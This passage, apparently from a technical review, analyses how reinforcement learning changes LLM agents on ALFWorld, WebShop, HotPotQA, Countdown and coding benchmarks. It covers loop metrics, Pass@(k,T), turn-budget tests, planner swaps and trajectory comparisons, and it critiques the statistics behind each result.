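The Echo Trap is repetition across attempts, which is different from looping within one. An agent may make the same attempt 16 times, finding the lamp, checking the address and stopping after three turns. None of these attempts contains a loop, but the model can't learn anything from comparing them. Another agent may get stuck in a different loop in each of its 16 attempts, so they vary but all waste turns.

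Researchers can measure loops within an attempt in several ways:

- The *repeat rate* is the share of actions that exactly match any earlier action in the attempt. Unlike the identical-repeat rate after an error, it also catches cycles of two or more actions.
- The *state-revisit rate* is the share of actions that leave the environment in a state it has already been in, including the state just before the action.
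- The *duplicate-observation rate* is the share of actions that return an observation the agent has already seen in the attempt.

In an invented attempt in the style of ALFWorld, the agent starts in the middle of a room and has to put a cooled mug on the table. The state is the agent's location and the mug's location and temperature.

| | Action | Observation | Repeated action | Revisited state | Duplicate observation |
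| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | go to table | There is a plate. | | | |
| 2 | go to shelf | There is a mug. | | | |
| 3 | take mug | You take the mug. | | | |
| 4 | cool mug | Nothing happens. | | yes | |
| 5 | cool mug | Nothing happens. | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | go to fridge | The fridge is empty. | | | |
| 7 | cool mug | You cool the mug. | yes | | |
| 8 | look at mug | The mug is cold. | | yes | |
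| 9 | go to table | There is a plate. | yes | | yes |
| 10 | put down mug | The mug is on the table. | | | |

The repeat rate is 30% (3/10), the state-revisit rate is also 30%, and the duplicate-observation rate is 20%. Only action 5, which resends a failed command, counts in all three. Action 7 repeats an earlier command but works this time because the agent is at the fridge. Action 8 changes nothing but is a reasonable check. Action 9 counts as a repeat under two of the measures, but the agent has to go back to the table to finish the task.

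Some studies count only movements. The *location revisit rate* is the share of trips to a place the agent has already visited. Here, that is one trip out of four, or 25%.

The best rate is therefore not always zero, and these rates are most useful for comparing agents on the same tasks. Even then, cause and effect are hard to separate. An agent that fails usually continues until it runs out of turns, which gives it more chances to repeat itself, so if training raises the success rate for any reason, the repeat rate will probably fall too. Comparing only the first ten actions of each attempt would reduce this problem.

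### Penalizing what the agent has already seen

In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce loops directly. The agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success whenever an observation exactly matches an earlier one in the same attempt. In the example above, it would lose 5% of that reward for actions 5 and 9 together. An agent that saw nothing new for all 50 actions allowed on ALFWorld would lose 1.25 times the reward for success.

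The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with PPO and this penalty, and trained another agent with GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps. They tested both agents on 128 ALFWorld attempts in rooms from training and 128 in new rooms.

| | GiGPO, seen rooms | Penalty, seen rooms | GiGPO, new rooms | Penalty, new rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 89.1% | 95.3% | 82.8% | 94.5% |
| Duplicate observations | 16.7% | 8.7% | 20.8% | 9.4% |
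| Location revisits | 31.5% | 18.9% | 35.4% | 22.1% |
| Different locations visited | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Target object found | 91.4% | 96.9% | 88.3% | 97.7% |
| Actions possible in the current state | 98.0% | 97.4% | 96.7% | 97.3% |

Both agents almost always chose actions that were possible in their current state. In the seen rooms, the agent with the penalty did so slightly less often than the other agent. Its higher success rate therefore didn't come from choosing a larger share of possible actions.

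The counts suggest that the improvement came from better searching. In the seen rooms, the GiGPO agent failed 14 attempts, and in 11 of those it never found the target object. The agent with the penalty failed 6, and in 4 of those it never found the object. That difference accounts for 7 of the 8 failures avoided in the seen rooms, and for 12 of the 15 avoided in the new rooms. Both agents usually finished the task once they had found the object.

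Chance could plausibly explain the difference in success in the seen rooms (*p* ≈ 0.06 in an unpaired test), but it is unlikely to explain the difference in the new rooms (*p* ≈ 0.003). However, the test covers only one trained model per method. The two agents also differ in their RL method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

Dupty and colleagues isolated the penalty's effect in a second experiment. They trained two agents with PPO for 100 steps, with the same settings and random seed, and gave only one of them the penalty. In the seen rooms, the penalty raised success from 39.1% to 57.8% and lowered duplicate observations from 59.3% to 37.0%. This time, the share of actions that were possible also rose, from 68.0% to 82.4%.

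This is probably because ALFWorld returns the same message, "Nothing happens", for every impossible action. The first such action in an attempt isn't penalized, but each later one is, because the agent has already seen the message. On this benchmark, penalizing repeated observations therefore also penalizes most invalid actions. Early in training, when about a third of the actions are impossible, the penalty can improve both validity and searching. Only the advantage in searching remained against the GiGPO agent, which already chose possible actions almost every time.

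Around step 50, both PPO agents had a training success rate of about 21%, but duplicate observations already made up 51.5% of steps for the agent with the penalty and 66.1% for the one without it. Fewer loops therefore came before higher success. The "Nothing happens" message had also become rarer by then, so the timing doesn't show whether better searching or more valid actions mattered more.

The penalty relies on exact matches between observations, which suits ALFWorld's fixed messages. It would miss an agent stuck in a loop in a terminal that prints the current time with every result, because no two observations would be identical.

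### Cycles on a shopping site

Wang, Zhang and colleagues drew diagrams of how agents move from one action to the next on WebShop, comparing GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, with an agent they had trained with RL. When GPT-4o failed, it often either clicked "next" again and again to see more search results, rarely opening a product, or kept opening a product and going back.

The measures above treat these patterns differently. Ten clicks on "next" give a high repeat rate but no duplicate observations, because each click shows new products. By a strict definition this isn't a loop, since the agent keeps receiving new information, although it doesn't use it. An agent that repeatedly opens a product and goes back sees the same results page each time, so about half of its observations are duplicates even if every product is new.

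The agent trained with RL had fewer failures dominated by "next", and it more often opened products and tried to buy one. This is weak evidence about what RL changed, because the two agents are different models and the diagrams have no counts. GPT-4o's prompt also included a long history of its actions, while the trained agents' setup kept only the last two turns. So GPT-4o's cycles can't simply be due to missing information about its past actions, although it may have used that information poorly.

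The trained agent still went back and forth between pages in many of its failures. It also sometimes bought a product that didn't meet all the customer's requirements. Such a purchase can end an attempt before the agent repeats any action, so an agent that buys too early may look better on every loop measure.

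## Testing whether planning improved

An agent that writes valid calls and avoids loops can still plan badly, like the shopping agent that buys too early or the parcel agent that uses the one change it is allowed before checking the address.

A higher success rate alone doesn't show that planning improved, because the agent may be carrying out the same plans more reliably or persisting until something works. If planning improved, the trained agent should solve some tasks that the untrained agent practically never solves, and it should often need fewer turns. Its plans should also be useful to another model, and giving it a correct plan should help it less than it helps the untrained agent. Researchers have tested the first two predictions by varying the number of attempts and turns, and the other two by separating the plan from its execution.

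### Counting attempts and turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure called Pass@(*k*,*T*). It is the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds when each attempt may last at most *T* turns. To estimate it, they let the agent make *n* attempts at a task with that turn limit and count the successes, *c*:

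Pass@(*k*,*T*) = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random all failed. If two of eight parcel attempts succeed, the measure is 25% for one attempt and 1 − 15/70, or about 79%, for four.

How the gap between the trained and untrained models changes with *k* depends on what training did. Suppose RL raises the chance of success per attempt from 10% to 50% on one task and from zero to 5% on another.

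| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First task, before → after | 10% → 50% | 81% → 100% | 99.9% → 100% |
| Second task, before → after | 0% → 5% | 0% → 56% | 0% → 96% |

On the first task, the untrained model catches up with the trained one when it gets enough attempts, which suggests that RL made the agent more reliable. On the second task, more attempts don't help the untrained model and the gap widens, which suggests that RL gave the agent a new ability.

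A widening gap only suggests a new ability, because no number of failures proves that a model can't solve a task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row, so the gap may widen because very rare successes became less rare. The new ability also needn't be planning. An agent that learned to write valid calls for a particular tool, having never managed to before, would show the same pattern.

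### More attempts

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two articles. Half were comparison questions, where the agent can look up the two subjects in either order. The other half were bridge questions, such as what nationality a film's director is, where the agent needs the first result to write the second query. The search tool returned one paragraph at a time from a set of ten, two of which held the facts needed to answer. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on example solutions to the same 200 questions.

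They then ran each model 64 times on 100 new questions of each kind. These are the success rates in percent with up to five searches:

| Attempts | Bridge: untrained | Bridge: RL | Bridge: SFT | Comparison: untrained | Comparison: RL | Comparison: SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 | 27.8 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 43.4 | 60.3 | 67.9 |
| 16 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 64.1 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
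| 64 | 77 | 81 | 73 | 82 | 86 | 85 |

On comparison questions, the RL model's lead over the untrained model shrank from 17 points with four attempts to 4 points with 64, so RL seems mostly to have made the model more reliable. On bridge questions, the RL model went from 2.8 points behind to 4 points ahead as the number of attempts increased. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave the agent new abilities on tasks where each search builds on the last.

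I think this claims too much for the data. The 4-point lead comes from six bridge questions, five that only the RL model solved and one that only the untrained model solved. Chance would often produce a split at least that uneven (*p* ≈ 0.22). On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, each model solved three that the other missed. An RL checkpoint from 150 updates earlier led by only one bridge question. The comparison questions also split five to one in the RL model's favor. Pooling both kinds gives ten to two (*p* ≈ 0.04), which is some evidence that RL made more questions solvable, but no evidence that it helped more with the sequential bridge questions.

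On the five bridge questions, the untrained model usually found the right first article and then failed to use it, for example by rephrasing the original question as its second query. The RL model copied the key name from the article into the next query. This could be better planning or just better reading. The improvement didn't require persistence, since the RL model had the same 4-point lead at 64 attempts when both models could search only twice.

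The turn limit matters more for the comparison questions. The untrained model's single-attempt success fell from 31.6% with two searches to 18.6% with five, while the RL model's fell only from 29.9% to 27.8%. In theory, extra turns can't lower Pass@(*k*,*T*), because the agent can leave them unused. The RL model had no lead with two searches, so its 9-point lead with five came from its success rate falling less under the longer limit.

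Fine-tuning reduced the number of bridge questions solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 73, whereas RL increased it. Zhai and colleagues point to a loss of variety. Over 64 attempts at a question, the untrained model produced an average of 40 different query sequences, the RL model 46 and the fine-tuned model 15. Extra attempts help less when most of them repeat the same searches. The RL model solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned model didn't, and the fine-tuned model solved one that the RL model didn't (*p* ≈ 0.02).

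Lost variety can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model was already 9 points behind the untrained one with a single attempt. The examples may also have been unsuitable for training. The researchers built them from the dataset's answer key, so the "expert" always searches for the exact titles of the two right articles, which a real agent may not know. RL also let the model learn from about 16,000 of its own attempts. The two kinds of training therefore differed in many ways, even though their questions were matched.

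Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, found a clear case of a closing gap. Their task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, with a calculator to check its arithmetic. From 99, 11, 46 and 48, for instance, it can make 44 as (99 − 11) / (48 − 46). All the models in this table could use the calculator, and the test had 1,024 new puzzles:

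| | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 35.8% | 59.6% | 73.7% |
| SFT, then RLOO | 56.6% | 67.0% | 74.0% |
| SFT, then DAPO | 66.0% | 72.7% | 76.6% |

RLOO, a method related to GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. It raised the share of puzzles solved in one attempt by 21 points but barely changed the share solved within 16. Puzzles on which the model never sampled a correct answer stayed hard, because RL has no correct attempt to reinforce when the whole group fails. DAPO discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and samples new ones. It reduced the share of puzzles with no correct answer in 16 attempts from 26.3% to 23.4%, a small change compared with its 30-point gain with one attempt.

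Countdown takes some foresight, since the model has to identify 88 and 2 as useful before it can use them. The RL models found such solutions much more often, but mostly for puzzles the starting checkpoint could already solve. This conflicts less with the HotPotQA results than it seems to, because the RL model's lead on bridge questions was only 1.5 points at 16 attempts, the most Xu and Wang tested.

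Zhu and colleagues tested their models with up to 128 attempts. With the full turn budget, the trained models kept their lead over the untrained ones as the number of attempts grew, on the four main benchmarks and Terminal-Bench. This suggests that RL extended what the agents could do in long attempts. The researchers had to shorten the attempts to find out whether the agents also needed less time.

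### Fewer turns

Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of attempts at eight and varied the turn limit. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates (%) before and after GRPO, with each benchmark's full budget in brackets.

| Benchmark | 25% of turns | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 → 28.7 | 49.1 → 55.1 | 58.7 → 68.1 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0 → 29.2 | 43.5 → 48.0 | 47.3 → 56.0 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
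| BFCL (24) | 3.0 → 2.5 | 15.6 → 17.6 | 21.2 → 27.0 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1 → 23.1 | 28.8 → 32.2 | 31.8 → 37.4 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

The trained model led on all four benchmarks with the full turn budget, by 3.8 to 12.5 points, but on none with a quarter of it. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, and on DeepCoder-MT it fell 11 points behind its untrained version at the tightest limit. This suggests that RL did not mainly teach these models to find shorter routes to the goal, since that should have helped them do relatively well when turns were scarce.

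A tight limit could also hide an advantage by making the tasks impossible. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculated a structural upper bound for each limit, the share of tasks that a perfect agent could finish within it. On FrozenLake, they counted the maps whose shortest path fits within the limit. On BFCL, they used the number of calls in the official solutions. On DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, a single correct submission is enough, so the bound is always 100%. The bounds fell at tight limits on FrozenLake and BFCL but stayed well above both models' scores.

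This rules out the simplest objection, but a real agent may need more steps than a perfect one. On InterCode-SQL, for example, it may have to look at the database before it can write the right query. We can also learn little from the BFCL result at a quarter of the budget, because both models failed almost every task.

The trained model may also have been unused to short turn limits. The prompt states how many turns remain, and during training that number always started at the full budget. The model could have learned to spend its first turns on rough drafts and, when given only two or three turns, kept doing so out of bad habit rather than because it couldn't plan.

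Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, varies the turn limit during training. Before each group of attempts, the software picks a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full budget. It writes the limit into the prompt and gives no reward to attempts that run out of turns, but leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at a programming task succeed within ten turns, but only four succeed within three. With a limit of ten, each success gets an advantage of +0.58, whether it took two turns or nine. With a limit of three, the four quick successes get +1.73 and the other twelve attempts get −0.58. Training then discourages slow approaches when the prompt states a short limit.

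BudgetMix beat training with the full budget by an average of 7.5 points at 25% of the turns, 5.3 at 50% and 4.0 at 75%, across four benchmarks, two model sizes and three RL methods. At the full budget, it was about a point ahead. Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO and BudgetMix also beat the untrained model by 4 to 7 points on every benchmark at a quarter of the budget.

RL can therefore improve what these agents do with very few turns, if the training rewards it. Better planning is a natural explanation, especially since BudgetMix also improved the model's choices in ordinary matched states. But the model may partly have learned to hurry when the turn counter is low, for example by submitting a complete program at once. Researchers could check this by giving the agent a short limit while the prompt announces a long one. The agent should keep much of its advantage if it plans better, but lose it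 if it only learned to hurry.

### Supplying a correct plan

A more direct test is to give both checkpoints a correct plan. In the parcel task, the prompt would tell the agent to find the lamp, check the new address, then set it. If RL mainly improved planning, the plan should help the untrained model more, which would shrink the gap between the two. If RL mainly improved execution, the gap should remain.

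Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this test on mathematics problems without tools. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which raised its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 35.2% to 65.0%. For each of 2,564 problems, GPT-4.1 used a known solution to outline the main steps, and graduate students checked the outlines. An outline for a number puzzle might consist of working out the possible remainders, listing candidates and then testing them.

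On the hardest benchmarks, the outline made both models worse, and it hurt the untrained model much more. The gap between them therefore grew, whereas we would expect it to shrink if RL had mainly supplied missing plans. Wang, Ming and colleagues suggest that RL helps a model form and follow strategies that suit its own way of reasoning. That may be right, but the untrained model may have done worse with a correct outline because it is bad at using outlines or because the longer prompt distracted it. As with tool descriptions, RL could have reduced this interference without improving the plans.

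No one seems to have published this test for tool-using agents before and after RL. *DCAS* (2026) reports a similar test on command-line agents trained by fine-tuning rather than RL. Training on planning examples alone raised success from 42.8% to 53.8%, even though the agent wrote no plan during the test. Training on both planning and execution gave 52.8% without a written plan and 55.8% when the agent wrote its own plan first, which was close to the success rate with plans from a leading external model.

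In that study, the agent trained only on planning didn't learn to use a written plan well. Its planning was visible in its turn-by-turn choices instead. Supplying a plan therefore also tests whether the agent can use one. A fair test would give each checkpoint the plan in the form it handles best, and would include a control prompt of the same length without a useful plan.

### Training and exchanging planners

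Some researchers make the plan a separate output so they can score it or pass it to another model. An early example is *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), in which a language model wrote a whole plan before any step was executed. The model received no feedback, so it could not recover from errors.

On long problems, RL raised the share of plans that could run to completion from 42.3% to 53.6%, and the share that also reached the goal from 34.8% to 41.5%. Among the plans that could run, the share that reached the goal fell from 82% to 77%. So the gain came from writing runnable plans more often, although some of the newly runnable plans may belong to harder problems. On a set of unfamiliar problems where the model had never produced a successful plan before RL, it succeeded 12.5% of the time afterwards.

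In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) split an agent into a planner, which searches the web and runs code, and a summarizer, which writes the answer from what the planner collected. Their method, RLTR, trains only the planner and uses a Qwen3 model as the summarizer without training it further. Another language model judges whether the planner made all the tool calls the question needs, and this judgment is the main reward.

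With Qwen3-8B as the planner, the agent answered 51.6% of 855 factual questions correctly, compared with 44.4% when the planner had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A version trained end to end with a reward for the final answer scored 45.2%. The summarizer was not trained, so the 7.2-point gain over SFT must come from the calls and the information they returned.

However, "planning" is a broad label for this gain, because the reward also penalizes invalid formats, repeated calls and tool errors, and the planner could improve by fixing any of these. The planner also took more turns after RLTR training, and an agent that searches more will often find more, even if it chooses its searches no better. Comparing planners with the same number of valid calls would show how much of the gain comes from better choices.

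*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) provides the best evidence that RL can improve plans. Its system uses Qwen3-8B to write research reports. A planner draws up a graph of searches and intermediate summaries, then revises it once after seeing the search results. An answerer then writes the summaries and the report. After SFT, the researchers trained the planner with RL, using a reward for the graph that doesn't depend on the report, and then trained the answerer.

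One experiment tested the plans themselves by giving those from four planners to the same outside answerer, GPT-4.1. The "joint" planner was trained together with its answerer on a single reward for the final report.

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT only | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| SFT, then joint RL | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| SFT, then planner RL | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
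| GPT-5 with a planning prompt | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

Training the planner with RL raised scores by 3.7 to 8.1 points, to about the level reached with GPT-5's plans. Neither the answerer nor repeated retries can explain the gain, because the answerer stayed the same and the planner could revise only once. The joint planner, whose reward is closest to the ordinary outcome reward, gained 1.3 to 4.2 points, roughly a third to a half as much.

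Part of this improvement may still come from more valid graphs and more searches. The planner's reward is zero for an invalid graph, and training raised the share of valid ones. The reward is also higher for graphs with more searches, so the trained planner could help by collecting more material. Comparing only valid plans with equal numbers of searches would be an easy way to test both explanations.

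An explicit plan doesn't automatically make an agent much better. *Plan Before Search* (2026) used RL to teach search agents to write a plan before they start. This worked only under certain conditions, including enough variety in the starting model's outputs. The general remedy was a round of supervised fine-tuning before RL. On average, the resulting agents scored 0.6 points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 0.8 points higher with a 14-billion-parameter one, than agents that refine their search results as they go.

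Exchanging planners is harder to interpret when the two roles have trained together. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B to find paths on a grid. One copy wrote and ran code, and the other checked the output and issued the final list of moves. The pair solved 10% of the tasks before training and 96% afterwards. When the researchers swapped the trained models' roles, the success rate fell to 6%. According to *Ablation Studies*, in the documentation for the project's software, PettingLLMs, this means the models are highly specialized for their roles.

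The swap doesn't show that either model learned to plan. Each trained model had to do a job it hadn't practiced, and the swap also broke any conventions the pair had developed, such as how one writes a path and the other reads it. Specialization wasn't necessary either, because one model trained in both roles also reached 96%. According to Zhao and colleagues, the code-writing agent learned to produce standard path-finding algorithms. Much of the planning therefore took place in the programs it wrote.

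Copies that had trained separately scored 16% as a pair. This could mean the two have to learn to work together, but each had also learned little alone, scoring 11.0% and 14.5%. A more informative test would replace one trained model at a time with its untrained version. If the pair kept most of its 96% score with an untrained checker, most of the improvement would be in the code.

Zhai and colleagues tried such an exchange with their search agents. They took the queries and results from one model's successful attempt and had either the same model or the other one write the answer. All four combinations scored between 13% and 15%, and the numbers of correct answers differed by at most two. The experiment was too small to show whether RL had improved the searches or the use of the results. It also used only searches from successful attempts, which hides most of the difference between good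 and bad searchers.

### Foresight or recovery

An advantage that appears only with many turns may come from better error recovery, because spare turns give an agent time to repair its mistakes. It may also come from better planning, because long tasks need many turns even when nothing goes wrong, and planning should matter most on those tasks. A quarter of the FrozenLake budget is about 17 moves, which excludes every map with a longer shortest path. The trained model could be better at planning long routes, but a test with that limit would not detect it.

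The second explanation is much weaker on DeepCoder-MT. One submission can solve any task there, so extra turns are useful only for reading test results and revising. On this benchmark, GRPO helped Qwen3-4B only when the model had turns to spare, and the same model also had an advantage in error states. Recovery is therefore the better explanation for ordinary GRPO's gains on DeepCoder-MT.

GiGPO and PPO, which give more specific credit to single steps than GRPO does, gave different results from GRPO on FrozenLake. At a quarter of the budget, Qwen3-4B scored 38.4% with GiGPO and 38.5% with PPO, up from 30.3% before training. On DeepCoder-MT, where credit for single steps is harder to assign, both methods left the model about 5 points below the untrained one at the same budget.

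To distinguish foresight from recovery, researchers should vary the number of spare turns rather than the total. On FrozenLake, they could set each map's limit to the length of its shortest path plus *s* extra moves. With *s* = 0, a single wrong move makes the goal unreachable in time, so recovery can't help. If the trained model does better than the other model at *s* = 0, it chooses better routes or follows them more accurately. If the two do equally well at *s* = 0 but the trained model does better as *s* grows, the gain comes from recovery.

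If the trained model leads at *s* = 0, one more test is needed, with the shortest route included in both models' prompts. If the lead disappears, RL had improved the choice of route, which is planning. If it remains, the trained model is just better at following a route.

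## Reading trajectories before and after training

The tests for planning change part of the agent's task, such as its turn limit or prompt. Researchers can also leave the task unchanged and read the agent's trajectories. If they run the starting checkpoint and the trained model on the same tasks in the same harness, the two sets of trajectories show how the agent's behavior changed, but it is harder to establish whether that change raised the score.

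### Counts, judges and human readers

Automatic counting takes the least effort. A program goes through every trajectory and counts tool calls, error messages, reasoning tokens or phrases such as "wait, that's wrong". The counts don't show what an action was for. For example, if a parcel agent writes "wait, that's the book" and then redirects the book anyway, the program counts a self-correction phrase even though the agent didn't correct itself. Counts also rise with the length of an attempt, so researchers need the rate per call as well as the number per attempt.

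A language model can also read two trajectories for the same task, choose the better one and describe how they differ. This can reveal changes that nobody thought to count. The judge shouldn't see any label that identifies the trained model. It also shouldn't see the final score, or it may simply choose whichever attempt succeeded. It should see each pair in both orders, because models often favor one position. Some pairs should come from the same checkpoint, to show how many differences the judge reports without any training in between. Even with these precautions, the judge may mistake a confident plan for a good one.

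People can check a sample of the counts and judgments. When two people label the same trajectories independently, their disagreements show which categories are unclear. But reading dozens of turns is slow, so the samples are small and miss rare errors. A judge that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of making no mistakes in 30 checks.

### Two runs that changed in opposite directions

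In the most detailed comparison of this kind, from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof and colleagues analyzed two RL runs that started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model and differed only in their training tasks, with the same method and settings. The "coding run", which is the main run from the earlier comparison, used short programming problems. The "freelance run" used freelance-style jobs that a language model checked.

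| | Coding run | Freelance run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns per attempt | +32% | −11% |
| Tool calls per attempt | +31% | −8% |
| Reasoning tokens per attempt | +116% | −42% |
| Self-correction phrases per attempt | 0.63 → 1.14 (+81%) | 19.7 → 8.0 (−59%) |
| Pairs in which the judge preferred the trained model | 25 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

Some of these percentages represent small absolute changes. In the coding run, reasoning grew by 35 tokens per attempt, while the model's total output grew by more than 2,000. The 81% rise in self-correction amounts to one additional phrase in every two attempts.

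Both runs began with the same model, but before training it wrote 0.63 self-correction phrases per attempt in one column and 19.7 in the other, probably because the counts come from different test tasks. The coding run's counts come from SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks. The freelance run's results and judged example come from a benchmark of questions about company filings. The two trained models might therefore have behaved more alike on the same tasks. Testing both models on both benchmarks would separate the effect of training from the effect of the task.

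GPT-5 judged 30 pairs per run. In one pair from the freelance run, the starting model took 113 turns and made 55 tool calls, while the trained model took 12 turns and made 6. The judge generally described the starting model as stuck in loops of malformed tool arguments, which the trained model avoided. In the coding run, it most often noted that the trained model made more tool calls, but noted shorter or leaner attempts in 8 of the 30 pairs.

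A general preference for long answers can't explain these verdicts, because the judge favored the longer style in one run and the shorter in the other. However, the judge may have known which trajectory was which, since it called one "the baseline" and the other "the post-RL trace" in its comments. Only 19 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks changed between pass and fail, so in most of the 30 pairs both attempts had the same outcome, unless the pairs overrepresent the tasks that changed. With so few pairs, the true preference rate could plausibly be from 66% to 93% for the coding run and from 56% to 86% for the freelance run.

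The trained models also scored higher on the tasks where their behavior was measured. The evidence for this is strong for the coding run but weak for the freelance run. The freelance run's success rate on the finance questions rose from 17.3% to 22.4% over 156 attempts, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.26, even if all attempts were independent). On the project's three core benchmarks, the freelance run averaged 15.3%, compared with 15.1% for the starting model.

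Still, the two runs are a good reason not to assume that RL generally teaches any one of these behaviors. A researcher might have concluded that RL makes agents explore more if they had seen only the coding run, or that it makes them more concise if they had seen only the freelance run.

### How the coding run collapsed

The coding run's average training reward began at about 0.47, peaked near 0.51 around step 35, and then fell to about 0.13. By the end, about 80% of attempts ran out of time. The released model comes from step 45 of 48, which Raoof and colleagues describe as before the collapse, so the worst of the decline must have happened in the last few updates.

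During the collapse, turns, reasoning and self-correction phrases all rose sharply, while tool calls and tool errors per attempt fell. The agent was thinking at length instead of acting. Self-correction increased both when the model improved and when it failed, so it is a poor sign of progress. The error count would also have been misleading, because it fell as the agent stopped using its tools.

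Raoof and colleagues think that the same pressure caused both the gain and the collapse. In their account, the reward stayed in the middle of its range, so more work on a problem could still raise it, until the attempts became too long to finish. This is plausible, but the run also had no penalty for drifting from a reference model. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld with and without such a penalty. Without it, the variety of the model's output collapsed after about step 70, and the final score was 72.5% instead of 79.5%. Repeating the coding run with a drift penalty would show whether more exploration has to end in collapse.

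### Do more tool errors rule out better formatting?

In the coding run, tool errors rose from 5.9 to 8.8 per attempt, and the error rate rose from 31.6% to 35.8%. Raoof and colleagues argue that errors would have fallen if the model had merely learned to satisfy a brittle parser. They attribute most of the extra errors to the model making more calls.

The arithmetic supports the second point. The reported error rates match errors divided by tool responses, not by calls. There were 18.5 responses per attempt before training and 24.6 after. At the old rate, 24.6 responses would have contained 7.8 errors, so about 1.9 of the 2.9 extra errors came from the increase in responses and 1.0 from the higher error rate.

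The first point is weaker because the paper doesn't define a tool error. On a command line, a test that fails or a search for a missing file can count as an error even if the command was well-formed and useful. Suppose 100 responses include 12 malformed calls and 20 failed commands before training, and 3 malformed calls and 33 failed commands after training. The error rate rises from 32% to 36%, although formatting has improved considerably.

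There is some reason to suspect an improvement like this. The training setup gave no reward to attempts that ended in a parse error, which discouraged them. The malformed arguments the judge saw in the freelance run also came from the model that both runs started with. Counting parser rejections, schema errors and failed commands separately would answer the question, and the saved trajectories should already contain the data needed.

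### Finishing and succeeding

An agent can fail by submitting a wrong solution or by never submitting one. If *C* is the share of attempts that finish and *Q* is the success rate among those, the overall success rate is

*S* = *C* × *Q*

For the coding run, *S* rose from 0.19 to 0.33 while *Q* fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Dividing *S* by *Q* implies that *C* rose from about 29% to 61%. Over 300 attempts, that means 87 finished before training, of which 57 succeeded, and 183 finished after training, of which 99 succeeded.

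The additional 96 finished attempts could explain the fall in *Q* if they were harder and the success rate on attempts that already finished before training did not decline. In that case, 42 of the 96 (44%) would have succeeded. The trained model may also have begun to submit more bad solutions, and the averages alone can't rule this out.

The calculation is valid only if both sets of figures come from the same attempts. Raoof and colleagues present them as results of the same 300-attempt evaluation, but elsewhere they report success rates of 23.7% and 35.7% for the same models and tasks. With those rates, completion would be 36% before training and 66% after.

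The tool counts provide a separate check on the success rates. Calls that mark a task as complete rose from 1.9% of 31.3 calls per attempt before training to 3.0% of 40.9 after, or from 0.59 to 1.23 per attempt. If the agent completed 29% of attempts before training and 61% after, it made about two of these calls per completed attempt in both cases, as we would expect if the harness asks it to confirm. The lower success rates therefore seem to match the trajectories that the team analyzed.

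If only the completion rate had changed, success would have risen by 21 points. If we count the drop in the success rate of finished attempts first, the rise in completion adds 17 points. Either way, the rise in completion adds more than the full 14-point gain, and the drop in the success rate of finished attempts offsets the excess.

This doesn't explain why more attempts finished. Raoof and colleagues say that the starting model often ran out of time, but the trained model took more turns and wrote more tokens, which would normally cause more timeouts. Attempts that ended in other errors also count as unfinished, so fewer fatal formatting errors could be part of the explanation. Or the agent may have found solutions it chose to submit, which would mean its decisions had improved. A list of how each attempt ended would help separate these cases.

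Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *AgentRL* how attempts ended in five environments. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on all five at once with a variant of GRPO, without fine-tuning it first. In the next table, "completed" means the agent submitted an answer, right or wrong. The last column is calculated in the same two ways as for the coding run.

| Environment | Completed | Success | Gain in success | Part due to completing more |
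| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 7.0% → 92.6% | 8.7% → 91.5% | 82.8 points | – |
| Databases | 95.7% → 99.3% | 48.4% → 72.2% | 23.8 points | 2 to 3 points |
| Knowledge graph | 74.7% → 94.7% | 35.3% → 72.8% | 37.5 points | 9 to 15 points |
| Operating system | 54.8% → 84.7% | 26.0% → 43.6% | 17.6 points | 14 to 15 points |
| WebShop | 72.5% → 98.0% | 17.6% → 58.5% | 40.9 points | 6 to 15 points |

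The same training therefore seems to have helped in different ways. On operating-system tasks, nearly all of the gain came from the model finishing more often. The untrained model already finished almost every database question, so training must have improved its answers.

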